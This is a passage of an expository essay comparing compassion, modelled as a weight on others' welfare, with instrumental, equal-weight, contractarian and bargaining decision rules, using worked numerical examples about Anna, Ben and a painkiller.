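# Compassion as a weight on others' interests, compared with rival decision rules

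## How another person can enter a decision

Compassion is concern for another's suffering that moves a person to relieve it. Ethics and decision theory both ask how this concern should affect a choice. Some writers hold that other people matter to a rational agent only through what they can do for her. Others hold that she should count everyone's interests as she counts her own. Intermediate rules give other people's interests some weight, but less than her own. Some philosophers doubt that one can weigh concern for a person at all. Much of the argument depends on a few technical terms and on the phrase "full weight", which people use in several senses.

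### Objectives, utility and welfare

An agent's objective function is the quantity that her choices aim to make as large as possible. It may be money, comfort, the good of her children, or some mixture. Since she rarely knows for certain what an act will lead to, she also needs a way to handle chance. The usual one is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines for an act *a* as

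EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, Pₐ(o) is the probability of an outcome if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The agent should choose the act with the highest total.

Suppose a person is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and she should carry it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for leaving it in rain and 8 for leaving it in dry weather, their order would be the same, but leaving it would have an expected utility of 4.4, and she should leave it at home. The decision therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

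Decision theorists measure those gaps with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, because multiplying all her utilities by the same positive number or adding the same constant to them changes none of her choices.

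The classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now use it for preference, so an outcome has more utility for an agent if she prefers it, for whatever reason. To avoid confusion, it helps to distinguish a person's *own welfare*, which is how well her own life goes, leaving out any concern for others, from her *total utility*, which is her own welfare plus whatever concern for others is part of her objective. In an act of sacrifice, her own welfare falls while her total utility rises.

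"Instrumental" has two senses here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning a theory of how to pursue one's ends, whatever they are. Someone can therefore be instrumentally rational in pursuing another person's good. Under an instrumental *rule*, by contrast, other people matter only through their effect on the agent's own welfare.

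### Compassion and related terms

Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas, in *Compassion* (2010), define compassion as a feeling that arises on witnessing another's suffering and motivates a desire to help. They separate it from general benevolence, which does not depend on suffering. Benevolence is concern for another's good as a whole, so a benevolent person wants her friend to enjoy a concert as well as to recover from an illness, whereas compassion concerns only the illness. Philosophers also distinguish benevolence, the disposition to benefit others, from beneficence, the actions that benefit them (*The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

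Empathy is sharing or imagining another's feelings, with or without concern for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* describes two ways in which it can come apart from concern. A detached recognition that someone is suffering may be enough to make a person care, without any shared feeling. And a person whom another's pain overwhelms may end up in "personal distress", which is about herself. She feels bad, but not *for* the sufferer, and leaving the room might serve her as well as helping would. (How far shared feeling leads people to help is an experimental question.)

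An act is altruistic if the agent does it, at least in part, to benefit someone else for that person's sake. It need not involve any sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a man too ill to use his theatre ticket who calls the box office so that somebody else can have it. The same entry reserves a strong sense of the word for acts that the agent expects to leave her worse off. Only the strong sense creates a problem for theories of choice, because it involves a conflict between the agent's good and another person's, which the ticket example does not.

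### Anna, Ben and one dose

Anna has one dose of painkiller. Keeping it is worth 4 to her. Giving it away is worth 6 to Ben and nothing to her, since she gets no favour in return and no warm feeling. If watching Ben suffer upset her, relieving that upset would be a gain in her own welfare and would count on her side of the comparison. The example sets that gain at zero so that the rules lead to different choices.

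Under an instrumental rule, Anna gives the dose away only if she expects a return to herself of more than 4. She expects none, so she keeps it.

Suppose instead that her objective is a weighted sum, a form that the economist Francis Edgeworth used in the nineteenth century:

total utility = Anna's welfare + λ × Ben's welfare

Her sympathy coefficient, λ (lambda), is the weight she puts on Ben's welfare when her own has weight 1. Her total utility is 4 if she keeps the dose and 6λ if she gives it to him, so she gives it if λ exceeds 2/3. If λ is 0.8, giving the dose brings her total utility to 4.8, while her own welfare from the dose falls from 4 to 0. She has then both maximised her total utility and made a sacrifice.

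An equal-weight rule gives everyone's welfare, including the agent's, the same weight. With two people, this is the same as setting λ to 1, so Anna gives because 6 is more than 4.

Small changes to the story further distinguish the rules. In one version, there is a one-half chance that Ben will later do Anna a favour worth 10 to her, at no real loss to himself, so her expected return is 5. In another version, there is no favour and the drug works on Ben only three times in four, so his expected gain is 4.5.

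| Rule | Original case | Favour worth 5 on average | Drug works on Ben 3 times in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | keeps (0 against 4) | gives (5 against 4) | keeps (0 against 4) |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.8 | gives (4.8 against 4) | gives (9.8 against 4) | keeps (3.6 against 4) |
| Equal weight | gives (6 against 4) | gives (11 against 4) | gives (4.5 against 4) |

In the favour version, Anna would hand over the dose under all three rules, so an observer who saw her do it could not tell from that alone which rule she follows.

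The example assumes that Anna's 4 and Ben's 6 are on one scale, which expected-utility theory does not supply. Ben's utilities are derived from his preferences, and multiplying them all by ten would not change any of his choices. But his gain would then be 60, and Anna would give him the dose at any λ above 1/15. If his utilities were halved instead, his gain would be 3, and she would keep the dose even under an equal-weight rule. A sympathy coefficient therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how a unit of one person's welfare compares with a unit of another's.

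### What expected utility leaves open

An agent who maximises expected utility need not be selfish. Expected utility theory requires only that her preferences be consistent. If she prefers A to B and B to C, for instance, she should prefer A to C. A mother who would rather die than let her child die can meet that condition. Selfish preferences can violate it, for example if a man prefers cash to a meal, the meal to a painkiller and the painkiller to the cash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory calls the idea that utility must ignore ethics a common misconception, and traces it to the selfish preferences that economists often put in their models.

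Outcomes can include more than amounts of money or comfort. According to *Risk*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, a problem is set up correctly only if its outcomes specify everything that matters to the agent, including fairness. If Anna cares about honesty, then "Ben gets the dose after Anna lied to him" and "Ben gets the dose" are different outcomes, and she may assign them different utilities.

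If a theorist may always redescribe the outcomes until a set of preferences fits expected utility theory, then no preferences can violate the theory, and it cannot serve as a standard for judging them. Some philosophers accept this and use expected utility to organise a description of what an agent wants. Others want limits on which differences between outcomes may count.

Absolute prohibitions also fit badly into a ranking of outcomes. Suppose Anna must never kill an innocent person, whatever is at stake. One could rank every outcome with a killing below every outcome without one. But nearly everything she does carries some tiny chance of killing somebody, and those chances would then outweigh all her other reasons. Defenders of prohibitions may fairly answer that any moral theory needs an account of risk and that theirs is still unfinished.

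So a benevolent agent can be an expected-utility maximiser, and the complaint that a maximiser lacks compassion needs to be more specific. Her objective may give too little weight to other people's good, or she may owe them something that does not belong in an objective at all.

### Three meanings of "full weight"

A demand that Anna give Ben's interests full weight can mean different things, and a rule can meet the demand in one sense but not in another. It can mean that she should give his interests *as much weight as her own*, that she should count *all of his interests, as he sees them*, or that she should treat him as *a separate person* and not only as someone whose interests add to a total.

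Suppose the drug would make Ben drowsy, and his daughter is coming to see him tonight. He would rather be in pain and awake. Anna looks only at the pain, puts his gain at 6, weighs it equally with her own gain of 4, and presses the dose on him. She gives equal weight to Ben's interests as she sees them, not as he does. Anna can also accept Ben's view of his interests and still give them less weight than her own. In the original story, Ben does want the dose. If Anna's λ is one half, she can ask him what the dose is worth to him, accept his answer of 6, and keep it because half of 6 is less than her own 4.

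Whether Ben's own view should settle the matter is open to dispute. The COMPASS Project's *On compassion* (2022), a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, says compassion involves attending to how the other person is in their situation, not to how one would act there oneself. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, people are not the final authority on their own good. Someone who says, as the Stoics did, that physical pain is not bad for him is mistaken on any plausible theory of well-being, and a friend who relieves it for his sake still acts altruistically. That argument is weaker against Ben, who is not mistaken about pain but has found something he cares about more.

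A different case is needed to illustrate the demand for separate standing. Suppose the dose belongs to Ben and is still worth 6 to him. Half of it would be worth 4 to Anna, and the other half 4 to a third person, Cara. Under an equal-weight rule, Anna should take the dose from Ben and split it with Cara, because their combined gain of 8 is more than his loss of 6. Many people would say that this wrongs Ben, even though the rule counts his loss in full, at his own valuation.

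*The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes the philosopher John Rawls's general charge that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A visit to the dentist makes sense because the person who bears the pain also escapes a worse toothache, whereas Ben bears a loss and other people get the benefit. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, rejected the charge in a passage that *Sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) reproduces. Hare argued that concern for someone means seeking his good, so equal concern for everyone means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, which does not deny that they are separate people. His reply succeeds if equal weight is all that we owe to a separate person. The same page contrasts Hare with Robert Nozick, who thought that using a person for someone else's benefit fails to respect the fact that he is a separate person, however carefully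 we have counted his interests.

An agent can also respect another person's separate standing while giving no weight to their welfare. If Anna would never take Ben's dose without his consent, but would not cross the room to give him hers, her λ is zero. She does him no wrong of the kind Nozick had in mind, but few people would call her compassionate.

### Five views

The main positions differ over which of these demands they accept. On the instrumental view, Ben counts only for what he can do for Anna. This is close to Thomas Hobbes's claim about how people in fact behave, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*: "No man giveth but with intention of good to himself". A weighted sum includes Ben's welfare in Anna's objective as one term among others and leaves the size of λ open. Equal-weight theories fix λ. Mill, for example, judged acts by the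 sum of their benefits and harms to everyone affected, according to the same encyclopedia's entry on beneficence. Other theorists think a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is suffering or badly off, so Ben's relief could outweigh a larger benefit to a person in comfort. Some take compassion to be a response to a particular person, which is closer to Martha Nussbaum's account of it as a judgement that something serious is at stake in that person's life than to any term in a sum.

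## Other people as means: self-interest, reciprocity and bargaining

In the painkiller story, an instrumental rule tells Anna to keep the dose because Ben has nothing to give her in return. Most dealings between people are less one-sided. Anna also needs help with her work, protection from thieves and someone to trade with, so even if she cares only about her own welfare, she has to consider how others will respond to her actions. Contractarians, who derive moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to, hold that these needs can support much of ordinary morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, they avoid assuming that people already want to behave morally. If their argument works, even someone who has no concern for others, and so would be unmoved by an appeal to compassion, has a reason to keep promises and deal fairly.

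### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes considers the objection that there is no such thing as justice, and that breaking an agreement is reasonable whenever it benefits the person breaking it. He attributes this view to a character he calls the Foole, in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* (Standard Ebooks).

Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already kept his side, or where some power can force people to perform. He argues that we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee, so a lucky escape does not make an act sensible if it was likely to ruin him. He also argues that where no common power keeps the peace, nobody can defend himself alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can enter their society only "by the error of them that receive him". Since he cannot count on such errors, he acts against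 his own preservation.

Hobbes applies similar reasoning to generosity. If a man insists on keeping things that he does not need but others do, they are likely to cast him out as a nuisance, so he has a selfish reason to give those things up. That reason would not persuade Anna to give up the dose, because it is worth 4 to her.

Hobbes's reply to the Foole is weaker against a secret cheat. Hobbes describes a man who "declareth" by his breach that he thinks cheating reasonable, but nobody learns this from a breach they don't discover. Suppose that a man gains 10 by cheating and would lose 100 if he were expelled. On average, he gains by cheating whenever the chance of discovery is below one in ten. Hobbes can say that people usually overrate their chances of escape, and that losing all one's allies is worse than a loss of 100. These points make honesty a wise policy for most people most of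 the time, but they do not refute the Foole in every case.

### Cooperation through repetition

Game theorists have worked out when the fear of losing a partner is enough to make self-interested people cooperate. Suppose Anna and Ben are neighbouring farmers, and each can help with the other's harvest (cooperate) or stay at home (defect). In each cell, Anna's payoff comes first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
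|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Anna gains by defecting whatever Ben does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true of Ben, so two self-interested farmers end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Repeating the game for a fixed number of harvests does not change this. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that they will defect in the last round, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

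If there is no known last round, cooperation becomes possible. Under the strategy in Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for ever. Whether this works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth now compared with the same payoff today. A low δ can mean that a player is impatient, or that the two may not meet again. If Ben plays grim trigger, Anna compares

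cooperating for ever: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

defecting now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Defecting gains her 2 today but loses her 2 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when δ, the weight she gives each round relative to the one before it, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Cooperation is worth 30 to her and defection 14 when δ is 0.9, compared with 3.75 and 5.25 when δ is 0.2.

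Anna helps Ben year after year, though her calculation includes no concern for him. Repetition makes this cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Always defecting is also an equilibrium for the two farmers, since neither gains by helping alone. Cooperation also requires Anna to expect that Ben will notice if she defects.

Ben's retaliation also has to hurt Anna enough to deter her. Suppose Anna could hire other workers if Ben stopped helping, and would then get 2.5 a year instead of 1. The threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If she could get 3 without him, it rises to 1, and she would have no reason to keep her side of the deal, however patient she was.

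### Who gets how much

Cooperation usually creates a gain that people can divide in more than one way. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, looked for the division that two highly rational people would accept if they had equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. He measured each person's gain from the no-deal point, which is what they would have if they failed to agree. He then set three conditions:

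- No other available deal is better for both of them.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.
- Ruling out deals that they would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice.

Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the *product* of the two gains. Because the units of each person's utility are arbitrary, he could rescale them so that the deal with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical region, where the first two conditions pick out (1, 1). Cutting that region back to the available deals removes only options that the bargainers would not have chosen, so (1, 1) remains the answer.

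Suppose Anna and Ben are splitting 10, their utility rises in proportion to the money, and both get 0 without a deal. If Anna takes *x*, the product of their gains is *x*(10 − *x*), which is largest at 5 each. If Anna would instead get 4 without a deal, the product becomes (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*), which is largest when she takes 7 and Ben takes 3. Each then gains 3 compared with no deal. If she would get 8 without a deal, Ben's share falls to 1.

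The rule does not require comparing Anna's utility with Ben's. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same deal still has the largest product. The rule therefore avoids the problem of scale that arises with a sympathy coefficient, but it also gives no weight to one person's greater need for the money.

Need can even count against him. Suppose that neither has anything to fall back on and that Ben is so poor that the first few coins matter most to him, so that his utility is the square root of his money. The product *x*√(10 − *x*) is then largest when Anna takes about 6.67 and Ben about 3.33. He has more to fear from losing the deal, and so he settles for less. Bargaining power sets the shares, which Rawls had in mind when he objected to the principle "to each according to his threat advantage". (Edgeworth gave his bargainers some sympathy for each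 other, and members of a coalition might agree to pursue an average of their utility functions, but Nash's argument needs neither.)

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

People who agree on terms may not keep to them, and when two people meet only once, neither can punish the other later for cheating. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, returned to the Foole's question with this problem in mind. A *straightforward maximiser* is disposed always to do what is best for herself. A *constrained maximiser* is disposed to keep to a fair joint plan, even when she could gain by breaking it, provided she expects others to keep to it too and expects to end up better off than if everyone acted alone. She defects against people she expects to defect, but she will cooperate with a like-minded partner even in a single encounter that nobody else will ever hear about.

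Gauthier argues that a constrained maximiser can expect to do better, because others will offer her opportunities that they deny to a known cheat. Whether she does depends on how well people can read each other and how many of them are constrained. Suppose half of a population are constrained maximisers, and people meet once, with the harvest payoffs. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate four times in five, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, he fools and exploits her one time in five, and otherwise both defect. Constrained maximisers then average 1.7 per meeting and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If the deception succeeds two times in five, constrained maximisers average 1.6 and straightforward maximisers 1.8. Straightforward maximisers also do better at the original rate of deception if only a tenth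 of the population are constrained, by 1.08 to 0.98.

Suppose the disposition does benefit the person who has it. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh sets out the further step in the argument, from the claim that it is rational to *acquire* the disposition to the claim that it is rational to *act* on it. The first claim can be true when the second is false. If someone offers a man a fortune to take a pill that will make him give away his coat on the next cold day, he should probably take it, but giving away the coat will still do him no good. Gauthier's case differs in that other people cooperate with Anna because they predict what she will do. But once her partner has kept his side of the agreement, she would still gain by breaking hers. Jean Hampton's criticism of Hobbes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also applies to Gauthier, raises the same problem. If rational people could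 not trust each other before the contract, it is hard to see why they should comply after it.

*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) suggests that the argument may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. When everyone chooses a disposition strategically, the make-up of the population depends on those choices, so nobody can take it as given. Gauthier later gave up the idea that an act is rational only if it maximises. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, he came to think it implausible that a fully rational interaction could leave some people without benefits they could have enjoyed without making others worse off. This change removes the gap between disposition and act, but only by revising the theory of rationality, and the Foole can ask why he should accept it.

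Gauthier's test of fairness also leaves out need. It measures each party's concession as a share of the most that party could have gained, and selects the split that makes the largest concession as small as possible. When Anna has 4 to fall back on, each party could gain at most 6 and each gives up 3, so Anna again gets 7 and Ben gets 3. But under Gauthier's version of the "Lockean proviso", nobody may start the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. If Anna's 4 came from robbing Ben, it would not count. Critics have asked whether self-interest alone can justify this restriction, because a moral rule that must be in place before the bargain cannot be a product of it.

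Gauthier also argues for leaving sympathy out of the bargain. If Ben cares about Anna and she does not care about him, he will accept poor terms for her sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Dimock thinks this is a particular danger for women, whom many cultures train from childhood to put others first. A contract that would be worth signing even if the parties felt no affection protects a kind person from this exploitation. Hampton, who rejected much else in the theory, agreed that self-interest should limit how much anyone has to sacrifice. I think this is the best thing the view offers compassionate people.

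### People and animals with nothing to offer

By the same reasoning, Anna has no reason to help someone who can neither repay nor harm her. Suppose she is changing trains in a distant town with the dose in her bag, and a man on the platform is in pain. She will never see him again and nobody is watching, so the repeated game does not apply. A constrained maximiser would deal with him honestly if he had something to trade. But he has nothing, and no joint plan would leave her better off, so she may walk past him.

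An infant is in the same position for some years, or for life if it has a fatal illness. A farmer can get what he wants from a calf by force, without its cooperation. We can do a great deal to future people, who can do nothing to us. In such cases, Anna gets as much after a breakdown in the repeated game as before it, and in the bargaining problem she can have the whole 10 on her own. Nash considered only situations in which both people could gain, so his theory does not cover the powerless, even to award them a small share.

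Some groups lack power because others have taken it from them. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describe patriarchy and white supremacy as contracts among the dominant to exploit everyone else. A contractarian can answer that excluding people who could cooperate wastes the gains they would bring. That is often true, but it makes the case against domination depend on whether the dominant group would gain more from cooperation. If a ruling group gets 7 from forced labour and would get 6 from free cooperation, mutual advantage gives it no reason to stop, and only something like the proviso condemns the forced labour.

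Nicholas Southwood objects that on a contractarian view, a wrongdoer has no reason to feel guilt, only annoyance at having acted against her own interest. Gauthier replies that people who live by fair terms come to care about those terms and about each other. They may, but their concern would be for their partners in cooperation, and the man on the platform is not one of them.

### How far the replies go

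Contractarians can point out that harming the weak often harms somebody stronger. A child has parents who will retaliate, and may grow up to be a useful neighbour. Old people depend on the young, which gives each generation a reason to treat the next one well. These indirect interests protect many children, but not an orphan who will never recover. They also do not protect people in the distant future. If a buried poison will start to leak in three hundred years, it will not hurt anyone Anna or her grandchildren will ever deal with.

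Insurance offers a broader self-interested case for supporting people with disabilities. Lawrence Becker argues that many of them already contribute, or could with some accommodation, and that everyone would benefit from a scheme that guarantees decent care to anyone who needs it. Anna may become disabled herself, so she has a selfish reason to join. But if her risk is 2% and the care costs 100, her expected benefit is 2, while a person born with the condition needs the full 100. Even if she would pay well over 2 for peace of mind, she would do better in a scheme that excluded that person. Equal premiums would make sense if the bargainers did not know their own condition, but in contractarian bargaining they do. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis reply that people who depend on care contribute by building trust, which makes cooperation easier for everyone. This brings more people into the contract,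 but a person must be capable of trust to contribute in this way.

Another reply is to appoint a trustee to bargain for those who cannot speak for themselves. Eggers, in *A challenge to contractarianism*, notes that modern contractarians treat the agreement as hypothetical, so it would be a mistake to exclude infants or animals merely because they cannot consent. A trustee could therefore state a calf's interests, but that would not make the calf any more useful or dangerous to the farmer, who could still get everything he wants without a deal.

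The trustee would have more influence if the bargainers did not know who they were. In Rawls's version of the contract, which *Contractualism and Animals* describes, they choose moral rules from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their particular qualities. A person who knows she is strong needs a reason to set that knowledge aside, and the natural reason is a prior commitment to treating people impartially, which contractarians had hoped to do without. Even with the veil, the contract may not protect animals. *Contractualism on animals*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, argues that a contract between rational agents, made initially on self-interested grounds, will give basic rights only to rational agents.

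The powerless get more protection if people with bargaining power already care about them. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Andrew Cohen's work, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If she accepts, she owes it to both Bob and Rosko not to hurt Rosko. Millions of people care about animals, children and strangers, so agreements like this could protect a great many of them. But a stray that nobody loves gets no protection. This approach also relies on the kind of concern that Gauthier kept out of the bargain, since Rosko is safe from Jane only because Bob cares what happens to him.

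## Another's welfare as one term in the sum

Gauthier kept concern for others out of the bargain, but many economists treat it as a preference like any other. Anna wants tea, wants quiet and wants Ben to be free of pain, and how much she will give up for each shows how strongly she wants it. The sympathy coefficient λ in the weighted sum from the painkiller story measures the strength of her concern for Ben.

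### Edgeworth's footnote

The weighted sum appears in a footnote on page 53 of Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Edgeworth was studying deals between two parties who have nobody else to deal with, such as an employer and a united workforce. Self-interest alone does not settle the terms, because there is usually a range of deals that cannot be changed to benefit both sides. He named this range the contract curve. Since one side's gain along the curve is the other side's loss, he thought they would need a principle of arbitration.

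In the footnote, Edgeworth supposed that the two sides have some sympathy with each other's interests, as people in a household do. If P is X's welfare and Π is Y's, X tries to maximise P + λΠ and Y tries to maximise Π + μP, where λ and μ are their sympathy coefficients. He claimed that as the coefficients rise, the contract curve shrinks towards the "utilitarian point", where the sum of the two welfares is greatest.

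Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing one unit of food, and each person's own welfare is the square root of their share, so the first mouthfuls matter most. If Anna takes *x*, her total utility is

√*x* + λ√(1 − *x*)

As she takes more, the first term rises at a rate of 1/(2√*x*) and the second falls at a rate of λ/(2√(1 − *x*)). These rates are equal when *x* = 1/(1 + λ²), which is the share she wants. If Ben has the same coefficient, he wants the same share for himself.

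| λ for both people | Share each wants | Range in dispute (Anna's share) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.5 | none |

With λ at 0.5, Anna and Ben both prefer a split that gives Anna 0.8 to one that gives her 0.9. Moving from 0.9 to 0.8 raises her total utility from 1.107 to 1.118 and his from 0.791 to 0.894. They still disagree about splits that give her between 0.2 and 0.8.

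The utilitarian point is an equal split here only because Anna and Ben get the same welfare from the same food. If Ben got twice as much welfare from any given share, and both had λ at 1, they would agree on 0.2 for Anna and 0.8 for Ben. The range of shares they bargain over disappears only if both are sympathetic. If Anna's coefficient is 1 and Ben's is 0, she wants half and he wants everything, so they bargain over how far below half her share will fall.

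Edgeworth thought that even selfish bargainers might settle on the utilitarian point, to avoid leaving the outcome to chance. If Anna and Ben tossed a coin for all the food, each would have an expected welfare of 0.5, whereas splitting it equally would give each 0.71 for certain. They could also choose the equal split out of sympathy.

Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, point out that sympathy keeps both parties dealing with each other by moving them away from the ends of the contract curve. At either end, one party gets no more from the deal than from walking away, so the deal may collapse. Levy and Peart also think Edgeworth expected each side to return the other's sympathy, which his formula does not guarantee.

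### A fraction that varies with distance

Edgeworth presented the weighted sum as a middle position between egoism and utilitarianism. For most people, he wrote, a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", which is more than nothing but less than the weight they give their own. He thought the fraction shrinks as the social distance between the two people grows. Suppose Anna's λ is 0.8 for Ben, 0.3 for a neighbour and 0.01 for a stranger. She would give up the dose, which is worth 4 to her, if Ben would gain more than 5 from it, the neighbour more than 13.3, or the stranger more than 400.

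The coefficient describes what a person would choose after calm reflection. She need not think about it whenever she acts. Edgeworth repeats the jurist John Austin's remark that a sound utilitarian need not have an eye to the general good while kissing his wife. Edgeworth's test of a utilitarian is whether, once he had collected himself, he would deliberately sacrifice his own greatest happiness to that of others. An outburst of temper therefore does not show that Anna's λ for Ben is low.

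### Becker's giver

In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) let other people's characteristics affect a person's utility, and used this to analyse families, charity, envy and hatred. His central idea was "social income", a person's own income plus the value to her of other people's circumstances. In the simplest case, Anna cares about what she and Ben can each consume, and she can give him money. She then acts as if she were dividing their combined income between them, except that she cannot take money from him.

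Suppose Anna has 100, Ben has 20, her λ is 0.5, and each person's welfare is again the square root of what they consume. Anna wants to keep 0.8 of the combined 120, which is 96, so she gives Ben 4. If an uncle then sends Ben another 4, the combined income is 124. Anna now wants to keep 99.2, so she cuts her gift to 0.8. Ben ends up only 0.8 better off, and the other 3.2 of the uncle's money in effect goes to Anna.

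If a tax takes 4 from Anna and gives it to Ben, she stops giving and they both consume what they did before. A tax of 10 does change the outcome, leaving Ben with 30 and Anna with 90. She would rather he had 24, but she has already cut her gift to zero.

Anna's giving also depends on its price. In the original case, she would stop giving if more than about 11% of any gift to Ben were lost on the way. Economists can therefore study giving with the tools they use to study the demand for bread. These predictions assume that Anna cares about what Ben ends up with. If she also enjoyed the act of giving, she would cut back less when the uncle's money arrived.

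The same formula describes spite when λ is negative. If Anna's λ for Ben were −0.5, she would accept a loss of up to 3 to stop him getting a benefit worth 6 to him.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton published a condition for the spread of helping behaviour that looks much like the weighted sum. A gene that makes an animal help a relative tends to spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*

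where *c* is what the help costs the animal, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Costs and gains are in numbers of offspring. Since *r* is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, help that costs one offspring must bring a sibling more than two, or a cousin more than eight. Anna's rule has the same form, since she gives Ben the dose if λ × 6 is greater than 4.

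However, λ describes what a person cares about, while *r* describes how likely two animals are to share a gene. A honeybee that dies stinging an intruder can satisfy Hamilton's rule without caring about anyone, and an adoptive mother may love a child who shares none of her recent ancestry. Clavien and Chapuisat (2016), in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, count an act as psychologically altruistic only if genuine concern for others was a necessary cause of it. Natural selection may explain why parents have that concern, but parents need not think about their reproductive success when they look after a child, and a direct desire to help is probably more reliable than such a calculation.

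Evolution also does not clearly favour people who maximise a weighted sum. Clavien and Chapuisat describe a model by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who asked which utility functions would survive in a population whose members do not know each other's types. Both pure self-interest and a fixed weight on the partner's welfare generally lost to a different rule:

(1 − *k*) × own payoff + *k* × own payoff if the other person did the same

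In the model, selection favours a *k* equal to the tendency of people of the same type to meet each other.

The harvest game shows how this rule differs from sympathy. Suppose Anna's *k* is 0.6. If she expects Ben to help, helping is worth 3 to her and staying at home 2.6. If she expects him to stay at home, helping is worth 1.8 and staying 1, so she helps either way. Now suppose she has a λ of 0.6 instead. If she expects Ben to stay at home, helping is worth 3 and staying 1.6, so she helps. If she expects him to help, helping is worth 4.8 and staying 5, so she stays at home. In this game, sympathy leads her to help only when she expects no help in return, so she would do poorly among selfish neighbours. Both calculations take Anna's weight as given and don't show how much she *ought* to care about Ben.

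### What he wants and what is good for him

Two people can put the same weight on Ben's good and still treat him very differently if one values outcomes as Ben does and the other relies on her own opinion of what is good for him. Anna relied on her own opinion when she pressed the dose on Ben, although he wanted to stay awake for his daughter.

Suppose Anna has 50 to spend on her teenage nephew. He values the cash at 10 and violin lessons at 4, but Anna thinks the cash would do him 3 units of good and the lessons 8. If she goes by his preferences, any positive λ (the weight she puts on his welfare) leads her to give him the cash. If she goes by her own opinion, any positive λ leads her to pay for the lessons. In that case, raising λ makes her willing to give up more of her own money for the lessons but does not bring her choice closer to what he wants.

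Concern of this second kind is not always a fault. A parent who did everything a toddler wanted would be negligent, and Anna may know that her nephew will be glad of the lessons in ten years. But she may also be wrong about him, or may be buying what she would have liked at his age. If she does not know what he wants, guessing from her own tastes may be the best she can do, but once he has told her, she needs a better reason to overrule him.

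### Altruism without utility numbers

Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, base their definition on this responsiveness to another person's preferences. They describe a decision-maker, the parent, by a function that takes the other person's (the descendant's) ranking of the options and returns the parent's ranking when she chooses for both. The parent also has *core preferences*, which decide between any two options when the descendant is indifferent between them.

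The paper first defines one parent as more altruistic than another if the descendant likes the first parent's choices at least as much as the second's, whatever his preferences and whatever options are available. When a parent has several equally good choices, the comparison is between sets of choices. This definition is equivalent to a condition on pairs of options. For example, if the descendant prefers the beach to the museum, and the less altruistic parent would choose the beach, the more altruistic parent must choose it too.

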